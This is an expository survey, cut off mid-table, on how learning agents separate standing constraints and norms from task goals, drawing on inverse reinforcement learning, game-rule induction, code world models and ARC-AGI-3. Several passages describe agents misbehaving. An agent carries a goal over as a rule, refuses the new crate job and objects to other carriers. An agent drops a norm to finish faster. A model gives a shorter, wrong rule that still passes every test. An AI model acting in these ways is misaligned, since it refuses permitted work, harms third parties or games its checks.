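# Telling standing constraints apart from task goals when a learning agent changes tasks

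## Standing constraints, task goals and why one task cannot separate them

A learning agent that watches someone work, or practises a task itself, picks up regularities, patterns in behaviour or reward that it could carry over to another task. Some are standing constraints, which are requirements on conduct that hold whatever the task, such as taking turns or not stealing. Others belong to the task goal, which is what a particular task rewards and what the next task may drop or reverse. The rest are incidental regularities, which come from the setting or from habit and which nobody requires or rewards. When the task changes, the agent should keep the constraints and adopt the new goal, and it can drop the incidental regularities.

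People face the same problem. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a care home worker on their first day, who has to work out where to walk without disrupting residents, when and how to change the television channel, and how residents line up for snacks. These expectations are unwritten, so the newcomer learns most of them by watching others and noticing their disapproval, while also trying to get the day's work done.

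In a simpler case, a worker carries apples each morning from a row of trees to a barn, where the job ends. On the way, the worker walks round a neighbour's plot that lies on the direct route, waits when someone else is at the gate, and keeps to the left of the path. The worker's next job is to carry crates from the barn to the trees.

Anyone who knows the farm can sort these four regularities. Taking things to the barn was the goal of the apple job, and the crate job reverses it. Walking round the plot and waiting at the gate are standing constraints, because the plot still belongs to the neighbour and other people still want to use the gate. Keeping to the left is this worker's habit, and nobody would mind if it stopped.

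The two constraints are also norms, which are standing constraints that a community holds and usually backs with sanctions, meaning observable penalties or signs of disapproval. Researchers disagree about how central sanctions are to the definition. Li and colleagues define a norm as a public classification of behaviour as permissible or impermissible, backed by sanctions, and distinguish it from physical obstacles and the agent's own task objective. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, a conceptual paper on what a robot would need in order to learn norms, instead counts an instruction as a norm when enough people in a community follow it and demand that others do too. Taking milk in coffee is common, but it is only a widespread preference because nobody insists that others do it. Queuing for the coffee is a norm, and on this account it would remain one even in a community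 so orderly that nobody ever had to punish a queue-jumper.

A learner that has seen only the apple job cannot tell which of the worker's four regularities are standing constraints, which are task goals, and which come from the setting. Delivery to the barn may be a standing rule for everything on the farm. The worker may have gone round the plot because carriers stumble on the furrows and bruise the fruit, which would make the detour part of the apple job, or because of a wire fence the learner has not noticed, which would make it part of the setting. Keeping left could be a rule of the path. Four regularities and three labels allow 81 sortings, and 65 remain even if the learner assumes that at least one regularity was a goal of the job.

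### The same problem in symbols

Most of the technical work on this problem describes tasks with four terms:

- A Markov decision process (MDP) models a task by its states, its actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and its reward: (S, A, P, Y).
- The reward is a number for each state, high where the task is going well: Y(s).
- A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state: π(s) = a.
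- A demonstration is a record of someone following a policy: s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, and so on.

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) sets up the problem in roughly this way, but adds a distribution over starting states and a discount factor that makes later reward count for less. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward from demonstrated behaviour, whereas the usual calculation computes a policy from a reward. It assumes that the demonstrator was doing the best thing available under the reward being inferred.

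Suppose that delivering a load earns a reward of 20 and each step subtracts 1, with no discounting. The way round the plot takes 10 steps and the way across takes 6, so going round yields 10 and crossing yields 14. A worker who cared about nothing else would cross. This worker goes round, so crossing must carry a penalty of at least 4. We can write this penalty as c + g, where c applies to crossing in every job and g applies only in the apple job, for example because crossing bruises the fruit. From the apple trips we can infer that c + g is at least 4, but not how it divides between c and g.

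| Standing cost c | Apple-job cost g | Route with apples | Route with crates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | Round | Round |
| 0 | 6 | Round | Across |
| 3 | 3 | Round | Across |

In the bottom row, the worker has a standing objection to crossing but still crosses with the crates, because saving four steps outweighs the objection.

A thousand more apple trips would not help, because each would give evidence only about the same sum. Amin and colleagues state more generally that, whatever fixed preferences a person brings to every task, infinitely many other rewards would produce exactly the behaviour seen in a single task. There are precise and more encouraging results on how much a well-chosen series of tasks can recover. Amin and colleagues also observe that the ambiguity is harmless as long as nothing changes, because an agent that always faces the same task can copy the demonstration and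 behave optimally without knowing why it is optimal.

Habits make constraints and goals even harder to separate, because IRL in its usual form does not account for patterns that the demonstrator follows for no reason. If the left side of the path were slightly longer and the worker kept to it out of habit, a learner that assumed the worker was optimal would have to conclude that the worker valued keeping left.

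An agent that learns from its own reward faces a similar problem. In NormGym, a simulated community where a newcomer must discover a hidden norm, the newcomer's reward at each step is R = R_task − λω. R_task is the reward for the newcomer's own errand, ω is 1 if its latest move broke the norm and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the penalty. The designers know both terms, but an agent that received only the total could not tell a move that broke a norm from a move that was bad for the errand. The newcomer in NormGym also sees a red cross, which appears for one step on anyone who has just broken the norm.

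Common advice on designing rewards widens the gap. In the standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto recommend that a goal specify what the agent should achieve and leave open how. By that standard, "apples in the barn" is a well-made reward, but it leaves out the neighbour's plot, which concerns only how the apples get there.

### Distinctions that look as if they settle the matter

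Philosophy and computer science offer several older distinctions between kinds of rule. If one of them matched the distinction between constraints and goals, a learner could sort the regularities it finds into constraints and goals by inspecting them, without needing a second task.

The best-known distinction between kinds of rules is John Searle's, between regulative and constitutive rules, which he restated in a special issue of *Argumenta* that Lorini and Żełaniec (2018) introduced. Regulative rules govern an activity that exists anyway. "Drive on the right" is regulative because people could drive without any rule about sides of the road. Constitutive rules create the activity they govern. The rule that a king moves one square at a time is constitutive, although it looks regulative, because it belongs to the set of rules that together make up chess, and a person who ignores enough of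 them is not playing chess. Constitutive rules typically have the form "x counts as y in context c". Regulative rules are commands, and Placani, discussing Searle's 1969 account, gives their characteristic forms as "Do X" and "If C do X".

In the farm example, the distinction between constitutive and regulative rules does not separate the goal from the norms, even though the goal defines the job. "Take the apples to the barn" has the form "Do X", and "if someone is at the gate, wait" has the form "If C do X". Both are regulative, since they govern walking and carrying, which people would do anyway. The standing constraint also depends on constitutive rules at least as much as the goal does, because the strip of ground that the worker avoids is the neighbour's only through the institution of property, which Searle treats as a system of constitutive rules.

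Even a complete set of constitutive rules can leave the goal open. Lorini and Żełaniec retell Hubert Schwyzer's thought experiment about a community where a priest plays through a game of chess once a year to learn the will of the gods. Checkmate by white means the crops will flourish, and checkmate by black means trouble. The pieces move exactly as they do in a chess club, but the rite lacks the idea of two players each trying to win. Lorini and Żełaniec argue that this idea belongs to the background of the rules, not to the rules themselves. An observer who learned every legal move from the rite would still not know what a player in the club was trying to do.

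Robert Nozick's distinction between side constraints and goals seems to fit better, and it captures something that a reward function misses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* explains it with a case in which person A can stop W from killing X, Y and Z only by killing B. If A's reason for not killing were the goal of reducing the number of killings, A should kill B. Nozick holds that A must not, because the right not to be killed limits what A may do and does not set A a target. On the farm, suppose a worker could keep three trespassers off the plot by running across it once. The worker would run across if staying off the plot were a goal to promote, but not if it were a side constraint.

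A penalty in a reward function is weaker than a side constraint because a large enough gain can outweigh it. With λ at 5, an agent crosses the plot whenever crossing saves it more than 5. Nozick himself, however, at one point allows some violations of a person's rights without consent, as long as the violator pays due compensation. According to the encyclopedia entry, that concession is hard to reconcile with the rest of his book.

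Whether a requirement is a side constraint or a goal doesn't determine how long it lasts. A courier may accept an absolute bar on opening one particular parcel, a side constraint that expires on delivery, while a person may pursue the goal of good health through every job of a working life. Amin and colleagues include both kinds of requirement in the part of a person's reward that stays the same across tasks, listing maintaining health and financial well-being alongside not violating moral and legal principles.

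The distinction with the most exact definition comes from the theory of computer programs. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat one run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as a set of such sequences. Informally, a safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Their formal versions turn on whether a run can still be rescued:

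- P is a safety property if every run that violates P has a finite opening stretch after which no continuation could satisfy P.
- P is a liveness property if every finite opening stretch, whatever has happened in it, has some continuation that satisfies P.

Their examples of safety include first-come-first-served and mutual exclusion, where two processes never occupy a critical section at the same time. Their examples of liveness include termination and guaranteed service, where every request is eventually satisfied.

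This seems to work on the farm. "Never step on the plot" is a safety property, because a single footprint violates it for the rest of the run. Letting only one person through the gate at a time is also a safety property, known as mutual exclusion. "The apples reach the barn" is a liveness property, because the apples may still arrive however long the worker takes. A learner might well adopt the rule that safety properties are standing constraints and liveness properties are task goals.

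The rule that standing constraints are safety properties and task goals are liveness properties fails in both directions. "Keep the room at 20 degrees" is a safety property, since the first moment at 19 degrees violates it and warming the room later can't undo that. Yet it is a task goal when it is just what tonight's hotel guest asked for, and tomorrow's guest may want 17. A nurse's duty to answer every patient's call eventually is a liveness property, but it is a standing constraint because it persists through every change of shift and assignment.

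| | Safety property | Liveness property |
|---|---|---|
| Task goal | Keep this room at 20 degrees | Get the apples into the barn |
| Standing constraint | Stay off the neighbour's plot | Answer every patient's call eventually |

A nurse's duty to "visit each patient daily" is a safety property by Alpern and Schneider's test, although it sounds like a demand for something good to happen, because once a day has passed without a visit, no later visit can undo the violation. Without the deadline, the nurse must only keep returning to each patient forever, and the duty becomes a liveness property. A hospital could impose either version as a standing obligation, so adding a deadline can move a requirement from one class to the other without changing its persistence.

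Alpern and Schneider also prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, but these need not be a standing constraint and a task goal. They are in "wait until the gate is clear, then go through", which combines a safety property, not entering early, that comes from politeness with a liveness property, eventually getting through, that comes from the job. A second theorem in the same paper shows that, if there are at least two possible states, any property is also the intersection of two liveness properties. For example, "stay off the plot" is the intersection of two liveness properties that are nobody's goal: "stay off the plot, or else end up standing by the trees for ever" and "stay off the plot, or else end up standing in the barn for ever". Any opening stretch can still be continued to satisfy either one. Nobody can end up in both places for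 ever, so only runs that stay off the plot satisfy both.

These failures occur because safety and liveness describe what happens within one run, while persistence concerns a whole collection of tasks. A requirement is standing if it applies in the apple job, the crate job and any job that follows. Two requirements can be worded identically for the apple job and still differ for the crate job, so no analysis of their form in the apple job can separate them.

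### Two ways to get it wrong

One error is to carry a goal over as if it were a norm. A learner that has concluded from the apple job that goods belong in the barn will refuse to take the crates out, or will bring them back after someone else has moved them. If it has also learned to enforce norms, it may object when other carriers do their jobs. A trained agent can be highly competent at pursuing the wrong goal. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization when the old goal matched the intended one only in training. The first consequence is that the crates do not arrive, and whoever wanted them will usually notice.

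The opposite error is to drop a norm as if it were part of the finished task. This learner treats the detour as specific to apples and takes the crates straight across the plot. The crates arrive four steps sooner than by the proper route, so the mistake looks like an improvement on any measure of the crate job alone, since such a measure leaves out the neighbour's losses. Amin and colleagues give an example from driving. It is easy to reward a self-driving car for parallel parking but hard to specify courtesy towards other road users, so a car might park successfully and box in the vehicles on either side.

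An agent cannot avoid both errors by keeping every regularity as a constraint, because it would then never move the crates out of the barn. If it instead starts each task afresh, it tramples the plot.

Breaking a norm can raise the task score, so a test of this ability has to score norm compliance and task success separately. *NormAct* (2026), a benchmark that gives agents everyday goals with an unstated norm attached, requires that in every scenario an agent can reach the goal either by following the norm or by breaking it, and that goal completion and compliance can be judged separately. Li and colleagues go further and build their test episodes so that an agent that takes the shortest path and ignores the norm will always break it.

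### Evidence beyond a single task

The most direct remedy is to watch the worker do the second job. If the worker also goes round the plot with crates, bruised fruit cannot be the explanation, and c alone must be at least 4 in the arithmetic above. Comparing tasks helps identify behaviour that comes from a task's goal. It is less useful for separating norms from habits, because the worker will probably keep to the left with the crates too.

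Forgone reward helps distinguish a standing constraint from a habit, because people seldom keep giving up reward for a pattern that means nothing to them. Going round the plot adds four steps each time, whereas keeping left adds none, so going round is more likely to reflect a constraint. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* gives the example of a hot day at the beach, where many people eat ice cream and many people stand in line for it. Everyone in the line would rather order on arrival, so the waiting is a sacrifice and is probably norm-guided, unlike the eating. The inference depends on how well the observer knows the alternatives, since a worker who had never noticed that the plot could be crossed would also seem to be giving up reward.

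Other agents' behaviour is also evidence. If every carrier on the farm goes round the plot but only one keeps left, keeping left looks like that carrier's habit. Sanctions are stronger evidence, because a neighbour who shouts at someone for crossing the plot publicly shows that they consider it a violation. Such evidence is scarcest where norms are strongest. People who obey a prohibition typically do nothing an observer would notice, they are rarely praised for it, and disapproval is less frequent where nearly everyone complies. Li and colleagues get round this by making sure that at least one background character breaks the norm in every learning episode, which no real community guarantees.

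Somebody may also state the rule, although people put everyday norms into words less often than one might expect, and few laws are posted in public. Games are an exception because their rules are usually written down, and rulebooks commonly have separate sections on how to win and how to move.

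## Learning the rules and the objective of an unfamiliar game

Researchers in general game playing build programs that can play unfamiliar games. They describe each game in a formal language that separates the permitted moves from the way to win, as a rulebook does. A change of objective alters only one part of the description, so the program is spared some of the sorting that the farm learner has to do alone. Later experiments gave the learner less and less of this help.

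### A notation with a separate place for the goal

The Game Description Language (GDL) describes a game as a list of facts and logical rules. Entrants in the general game playing competition receive the description of a new game, get a few seconds to process it, and then play. Most of the description concerns four predicates, which are statements that hold or fail in a given position. Cropper, Evans and Law (2019), in *Inductive general game playing*, define them roughly as follows:

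- `legal(r, m)`: move m is available to player r in the current position.
- `next(f)`: fact f will be true in the next position.
- `terminal`: the game is over.
- `goal(r, n)`: player r has reward n in the current position.

Other predicates include `true`, for facts about the current position, and `does`, for the moves the players have just chosen. Anything that the rules do not derive counts as false. Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, point out that this applies to the board too, so a mark made three turns ago is still there only because a `next` rule carries it forward. In Markov decision process terms, `next` gives the transitions, `goal` gives the reward, and `legal` lists the actions available in each state.

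Tic-tac-toe has a misère version, in which the player who gets three in a row loses. The two games compare like this:

| Predicate | Tic-tac-toe | Misère tic-tac-toe |
|---|---|---|
| `legal` | On your turn, mark any blank cell | The same |
| `next` | The cell takes your mark and the turn passes | The same |
| `terminal` | Someone has three in a row, or the board is full | The same |
| `goal` | 100 for the player with the line, 0 for the other, 50 each for a draw | 0 for the player with the line, 100 for the other, 50 each for a draw |

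If `line(P)` means that player P has three in a row, and `:-` means "if", the whole difference lies in two rules. The ordinary game has

`goal(P, 100) :- line(P).`
`goal(P, 0) :- line(Q), distinct(P, Q).`

and the misère game has the same two rules with the 100 and the 0 exchanged.

Suppose X holds the top-left and top-centre cells, O holds the left and centre cells of the middle row, and X is to move. Five cells are blank, so X has five legal moves in either game. Marking the top-right cell produces the same board and ends the game in both cases, but it earns X 100 in the ordinary game and 0 in the misère game.

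A learner that stores the four predicates separately can keep three of them when the game changes and relearn only `goal`. It can even keep the concept of a line, which `terminal` still uses. One finished game is enough to show that the rewards are swapped, if the learner assumes they still depend on lines. A learner that stored only a policy for the ordinary game, such as "complete a line whenever you can", would take the top-right cell and lose, although all its moves would be legal. The policy does not separate the rules from the player's goal, so the learner cannot tell from it which part to change.

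A GDL description sometimes puts what most people would call a rule of the game into the goal. Cropper and colleagues include a single-player version of Fizz Buzz, in which the player should replace multiples of three with "fizz", multiples of five with "buzz" and multiples of both with "fizzbuzz". In the GDL version, however, a player who reaches 9 may legally say "9", "fizz", "buzz" or "fizzbuzz". The `next` rules count the correct answers, and `goal` gives a score of 100 for 30 correct answers, 75 for 25 to 29, 50 for 20 to 24, and less below that. The requirement to answer correctly is therefore part of the reward, and a learner that replaced `goal` for a new task would lose it.

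### Learning the rules from records of play

Cropper and colleagues reversed the task of the general game playing competition. In inductive general game playing, the learner receives records of play and has to find the rules that produced them. The dataset covers 50 games from the competition, including Rock Paper Scissors, Sudoku, Sokoban and checkers. Their reference descriptions range from 2 to 101 rules.

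For each game, a program generated 1,000 episodes of at most 100 steps, with every player choosing at random among the legal moves. The researchers then cut the records into triples (B, E⁺, E⁻). B holds background facts, such as the current position. E⁺ holds the statements about one target predicate that are true there, and E⁻ holds those that are false. If a player can move up or down but not left or right, the triple for `legal` contains:

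- E⁺ = {legal(p1, up), legal(p1, down)}
- E⁻ = {legal(p1, left), legal(p1, right)}

The learner looks for a set of rules H that, together with B, implies everything in E⁺ and nothing in E⁻. The same H must work for every triple. For `next`, B comes from one position and E⁺ from the position after it.

The researchers compared four systems for inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that fit examples. Aleph takes one example, builds the most specific rule that covers it, and then looks for a more general one. ASPAL translates the whole search into a single problem for a logic solver. Metagol fills in rule templates. ILASP*, an existing system adapted for this dataset, looks for the shortest set of rules and discards candidates that imply a false example. Each system had 30 minutes per predicate. For comparison, a nearest-neighbour method answered from the five most similar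 positions it had seen.

The percentages of tasks that each method solved perfectly were:

| Method | `goal` | `legal` | `next` | `terminal` | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aleph | 32 | 18 | 4 | 16 | 18 |
| ASPAL | 4 | 18 | 0 | 18 | 10 |
| Metagol | 48 | 28 | 6 | 52 | 34 |
| ILASP* | 46 | 44 | 18 | 52 | 40 |
| Nearest neighbour | 34 | 22 | 0 | 18 | 19 |

ILASP*, the best system, solved only 40% of the tasks. Its average accuracy was much higher, at 86% when true and false examples counted equally, but small errors in the rules compound when a planner looks many moves ahead. The hardest predicate to learn was `next`, whose definitions depend on the most other concepts. The objective was not especially hard to learn, though some goals had long definitions. The reference definition for Connect Four has 14 rules, and it would need more than 400 conditions without helper concepts such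 as a line. Most failures were timeouts rather than wrong answers.

Those scores are out of date. A survey, *Inductive logic programming at 30* (2021), concluded that methods that invent their own helper concepts were still too weak to do well on the dataset. *Learning logic programs by discovering where not to search* (2022) then reported that two newer systems, Popper and Disco, reached 100% accuracy on tasks from three of the games. In *ALBI* (2026), Benterki, Vain and colleagues had language models propose rules, tested them with a logic interpreter, and returned the failures to the model. Three models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT 5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, each solved all 30 tasks in a benchmark that includes nine from the game dataset, as did Popper.

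Benterki and colleagues replaced every meaningful predicate name with a code such as p₁ to check that the models were not guessing from names. The models still solved every task, though Gemini's average number of rounds rose from 1.7 to 2.6 and GPT's from 1.4 to 1.9. The nine tasks are a small part of a dataset with 50 games and four predicates each, so the result is not a score for the whole dataset. It shows that inferring a game rule from labelled examples is no longer out of reach, as it was in 2019.

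All of these experiments, however, give the learner labelled examples. Each task names its target predicate, so the learner never has to work out whether three in a row is what the players want, what ends the game, or a coincidence. For `legal`, the learner also receives a full list of which moves were available and which were not. Kaiser's earlier system, which Cropper and colleagues describe, learned legal moves and win conditions from videos, but the videos were provided as examples of correct and incorrect play.

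Without the labels, someone watching skilled misère tic-tac-toe sees players avoid three in a row whenever they can, which looks just like a prohibition. An observer who took it for a standing constraint would also avoid three in a row in ordinary tic-tac-toe, where it wins the game.

Random play avoids this confusion because random players have no objective that could be mistaken for a rule. However, Flynn (2020) notes in *Inducing game rules from varying quality game play* that random games often hit the step limit before reaching a goal state and can leave whole sections of the rules unused. Skilled players, by contrast, leave out legal moves that are bad. Flynn generated skilled play with Sancho, the program that won the 2014 competition, and trained three of the same learning systems on random games, skilled games and mixtures. Some games were easier to learn from one kind of play, but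 there was no statistically significant overall trend. The learners also received examples sorted by predicate, so the experiment does not show how well they could tell a bad move from an illegal one by watching.

### Language models that write the rules as code

Recent work usually starts from a description in ordinary language. A language model could read the description and work out the consequences of each move itself, and current models do this quite well. Świechowski and colleagues gave models the GDL rules of 35 games, a position, and the players' moves. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced an entirely correct next position in 95.6% of cases on average, but did less well when it had to list every legal action. If its errors were independent, it would have about a 64% chance of getting ten steps in a row right.

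Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, instead had the language model write the game as a Python program, which an ordinary search algorithm then used for planning. They call the program a code world model. It contains separate functions for:

- the state that follows an action, including whether the game has ended;
- the legal actions in a state;
- the reward for a state;
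- what each player can observe;
- the probabilities of chance events, such as a card deal.

The agent first plays a few complete games with random moves and records the states, observations, rewards and legal actions at each step. The language model receives these records along with the written rules and produces a first version of the program. Each recorded transition then becomes a set of unit tests, which check whether the program predicts the same next state, observations and rewards, identifies the same legal actions, and runs without errors. When a test fails, the language model receives the error report and writes a revised version. This continues until the program passes every test or the budget runs out.

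The researchers tried two ways of organising the revisions. One was a single continuing conversation. The other kept a tree of candidate programs and usually revised either a program that already passed many tests or one that had received little attention. For games with hidden information, the model also wrote a function that guesses the hidden state from what a player has seen.

Lehrach and colleagues tested the method on ten games, including five with hidden information and four that were newly invented. In nine of the ten games, the resulting agent matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its moves directly.

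Like GDL, a code world model keeps a game's rules separate from its objective, so switching from tic-tac-toe to misère requires changing only the reward function. The search algorithm then finds new tactics by itself. But the separation again comes from outside the learner. The written rules include how to win, the programming interface has a reward function, and the recorded games contain rewards and lists of legal actions.

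### A rule that the tests never trigger

Passing every test shows only that a program matches the game in the positions tested. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, studied a small army game with an added tiebreak, which decides the winner by material when the game reaches its length limit. This rule decided 2.5% of random games but about half of games between competent players. A program without the rule could pass all tests drawn from random play, and it agreed with the true game in at least 98% of the states a planner visited.

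The planner using the incomplete program nevertheless won only 40.4% of its games against a planner using the true rules, over 4,800 games. Two planners with the true rules scored about 49.5%, so the missing rule lowered the win rate by 9.1 percentage points. Measuring accuracy over states hid the problem because the program was wrong in only a tiny share of states, but those states decided games.

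The probability of missing such a rule follows from a short calculation. Let r be the rule's rarity, meaning the probability that one random game triggers it. One game fails to trigger it with probability 1 − r. If the N games in the test set are independent, the probability that none of them triggers it is

(1 − r)^N.

Aguilar Martín multiplies this by the cost of playing without the rule to get the expected harm. With r = 0.025 and a cost of 9.1 points:

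| Random games in the test set | Probability of missing the rule | Expected loss in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.60 | 5.5 points |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.7 points |
| 200 | 0.006 | 0.06 points |

A hundred games would be a reasonable test for this rule, but would have a 99% chance of missing a rule that comes up once in 10,000 games. Bringing that risk below 5% would take about 30,000 games. The formula covers only the risk that a rule never appears in the sample. A language model may also see examples of a rule and still fail to write it into the program.

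Aguilar Martín found this second kind of failure repeatedly. When the written description left out the tiebreak, models in the GPT-5 family did not recover it from example transitions, even when the examples targeted it. He concludes that the models were translating rules into code, not inferring them. That conclusion fits the pipeline he tested better than it fits language models in general, since Benterki and colleagues found that GPT 5.4 Pro could infer rules from examples. It may matter that Benterki and colleagues told the model which predicate to define, whereas an apparently complete rulebook gives a model little indication that a rule is missing.

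Prohibitions have the same problem when the situations they cover are rare. Suppose nobody on the farm may bring a cart through the yard while the vet is treating an animal, and the vet comes on one morning in forty. A newcomer who watches for 20 mornings has a 60% chance of never seeing the vet. Even when the vet comes, the newcomer may see only carriers using another path, which they might do for many reasons. Seeing somebody rebuked for breaking the rule would be a clearer lesson, but if that happens on one vet morning in ten, the chance of it is 0.25% per morning. The newcomer has a 78% chance of not seeing a rebuke in 100 mornings.

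Unit tests for games compare whole lists of legal actions, so they can catch a missing prohibition in any position where it applies, even if nobody tries the prohibited move. Without these lists, the only evidence of a prohibition is that nobody makes the move. *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025) gives language models a problem of this kind. The models see a few examples of legal play in games such as chess and blackjack, where each game has a hidden special rule, and have to state the rules.

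A preference for short rules makes the problem worse when there are no examples of violations. In one of Benterki and colleagues' program analysis tasks, which had no negative examples, GPT 5.4 Pro first found a correct rule. When asked to simplify its answer, it gave a shorter rule that was incorrect but still passed every test. A learner that drops conditions it has never needed will likewise tend to drop prohibitions.

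Better sampling can help with rare rules, but the best sample depends on the rule. Aguilar Martín built a game called Beacon in which a faulty function for guessing hidden states passed all 8,156 checks from 2,000 random games, then lost every real game. Replacing one random game with a game played by a trusted, competent planner exposed the fault, because good players seek out situations that random players miss. Competent play would work less well for learning a prohibition, because well-behaved agents avoid the forbidden act. In that case, a newcomer's mistakes may be more informative than an expert's example.

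Another remedy is to write tests that deliberately break the rules. Serapio, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models*, trained a small model to write game code and used a larger one to write about five test scenarios per game from the rules. The scenarios cover boundary conditions, such as a draw at the maximum number of turns, and check that the program rejects illegal actions. Testing for violations then no longer depends on luck, but it covers only the rules in the written description.

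### When nobody states the rules or the goal

The problem is harder when the learner has neither a rulebook nor labelled examples. In *From Gameplay Traces to Game Mechanics*, Jiwatode, Dockhorn and Rosenhahn (2026) gave language models short records of simple video games and asked them to reconstruct the rules in the Video Game Description Language. A description in this language has one section for what happens when objects meet and another for how the game is won or lost. In the condition with the least information, the model received only grids of symbols from successive moments of play and had to infer both sections.

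Jiwatode and colleagues compared writing the description directly with drafting a causal model first. Blinded judges preferred the descriptions drafted from a causal model in up to 81% of comparisons. The judges were themselves language models, and they rated whole descriptions, so the result does not show how often a model mistook the objective for a mechanic. The records were also at most ten frames long, so they gave little chance to see how a game ends.

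*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) tests the same ability with new turn-based games on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. The player has up to five keys, an undo key and the ability to select a cell. The games contain no words or numbers, and the agent's instructions are to win, with no explanation of what winning means. The agent has to discover how objects behave and which state ends a level. The first level of each game is easy so that a player can find the objective early, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

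The score rewards efficiency. If a person from the reference group needed h actions for a level and the agent needed a, the agent scores (h/a)² on that level, up to a cap, and later levels count for more. An agent that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 scores 1% on that level. People could solve all the games. In March 2026 the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%, and three others scored between 0.1% and 0.4%.

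By September 2026, results were very different. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own visible notes. It scored 99.9% when it could also keep its hidden reasoning between turns and use context compaction, which replaces a long working history with a shorter summary. In the second setup, at its highest effort setting, the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer per level on average.

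The model kept notes on objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans in a compact notation it made up for each game. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote programs to search for solutions to a maze game and another program to check its predictions against what it observed.

These results show that a language-model agent can discover both mechanics and objectives without being told either, at least in closed games with fixed rules. They provide less evidence about whether the agent keeps the two apart, because finishing a level requires a good enough grasp of both and the score combines them. A mistaken belief about a rule that never affects play does not lower the score.

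A direct test would give the agent a second game with the same mechanics and the opposite objective, such as misère tic-tac-toe after ordinary tic-tac-toe. ARC-AGI-3's design discourages such pairs. The foundation considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. For a game and its misère version, one program with a switch for the objective would be close to 50% shorter. The rule keeps the games varied, but it also leaves out the comparison that would show what an agent carries over when only the goal changes.

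### Illegal moves and forbidden acts

Learning a game's rules perfectly would not be enough for the farm, where a carrier can walk across the neighbour's plot and will reach the barn sooner by doing so. Cropper and colleagues explain that `legal` gives the actions available in each position, and that no other actions can be performed. In ARC-AGI-3, invalid actions leave the state unchanged. An illegal move does not help the player in either case.

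GDL has no separate way to mark an act as possible but forbidden. A designer could leave crossing the plot out of `legal`. A planner would then never cross, but its model could not represent a carrier who did, or predict that the neighbour would shout. The designer could instead allow the crossing and make `goal` subtract points for it, much as Fizz Buzz withholds points for a wrong answer. The planner could then weigh the penalty against the four steps saved by crossing. But the prohibition would be part of the objective, so replacing the apple job's `goal` with the crate job's would delete it unless someone copied it across.

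The prohibition carries over to a new task only if there is a separate record, alongside `legal` and `goal`, of which possible acts are forbidden. NormGym provides such a record through its separate penalty for breaking the hidden norm.

Observations also prove different things about game rules and prohibitions. If a player makes a move in a recorded game, that move was legal in that position, and a learner that had ruled it out must correct its rules. If another carrier crosses the plot, the learner learns only that crossing is possible. The crossing may be a violation, and if the neighbour then shouts, the shout is evidence for the prohibition. A learner that treated the farm as a game would instead conclude that crossing is allowed and remove the prohibition from its rules. Methods that infer forbidden acts from demonstrations must therefore assume that the demonstrator could have done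 the forbidden thing and usually had something to gain by it.

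## Splitting a reward into a part shared by all tasks and a part that changes

To infer a prohibition from the worker's detour, a learner needs to know what the worker stood to gain by crossing in each job. Amin and colleagues build this knowledge into a problem they call repeated inverse reinforcement learning. A person carries out a series of tasks, and in each one acts optimally for the reward

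Y = θ + R.

R is the task reward, which changes from task to task and is known to the learner. The learner has to infer θ, the person's standing preferences, which stay the same across tasks. Both assign a number to each state. On the farm, R contains the reward for a delivery and the penalty for each step, and θ contains any aversion the worker has to crossing the plot. The learner also knows the layout of the farm and what each action does.

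In the apple job, the standing penalty c and the apple-only penalty g added up to at least 4. Here c belongs to θ and g belongs to R, so the learner is assumed to know g already. If crossing bruises fruit worth 1 unit, then g is 1 and the apple trips show that c is at least 3. They don't set an upper limit, because the worker would go round whether c was 3 or 300. Tasks with different rewards can set other limits on the same θ.

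### What any series of tasks could reveal

Some differences between rewards never affect behaviour. If θ rises by 5 in every state, every policy gains the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Amin and colleagues call two rewards behaviourally equivalent if they lead to the same optimal policies in every possible task. They prove that θ and θ′ are equivalent exactly when they differ by the same constant in every state.

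If θ and θ′ differ by more than a constant, some task can distinguish people who hold them. Consider a task with R = −θ′. A person with preferences θ′ receives a total reward of zero in every state and has no reason to prefer any policy. A person with preferences θ receives θ − θ′, which is higher in some state j than in some other state i. If the task lets people choose between staying in i and moving to j for good, the person with θ will always move, while the person with θ′ may do either. Adding a constant to θ doesn't change which policies are best, so the learner can set θ to zero in one reference state and measure its other values relative to that state.

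The known task reward R also fixes the scale of the unknown reward. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) studied an earlier version of the problem without R, in which the learner could change only the environment, as a psychologist might rebuild a mouse's maze. Watching behavior in different environments leaves both the scale of the reward and an added constant undetermined. A mouse that values four places at 1, 2, 3 and 4 behaves in every maze like one that values them at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Adding R fixes the scale, because someone who objects twice as strongly will turn down task rewards that would have persuaded them before. On the farm, R is measured in steps, so the strength of the worker's objection can be measured in steps too.

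### When the learner can choose the tasks

Suppose the farm manager can move the pick-up and drop-off points, and each step lowers the worker's reward by one unit. A shortcut across the plot would save 2 steps in the first job and 6 in the second, and the worker goes around both times. In the third job it would save 9 steps, and the worker crosses the plot.

| Steps saved by crossing | Worker's route | Penalty for crossing |
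|---|---|---|
| 2 | Round | At least 2 |
| 6 | Round | At least 6 |
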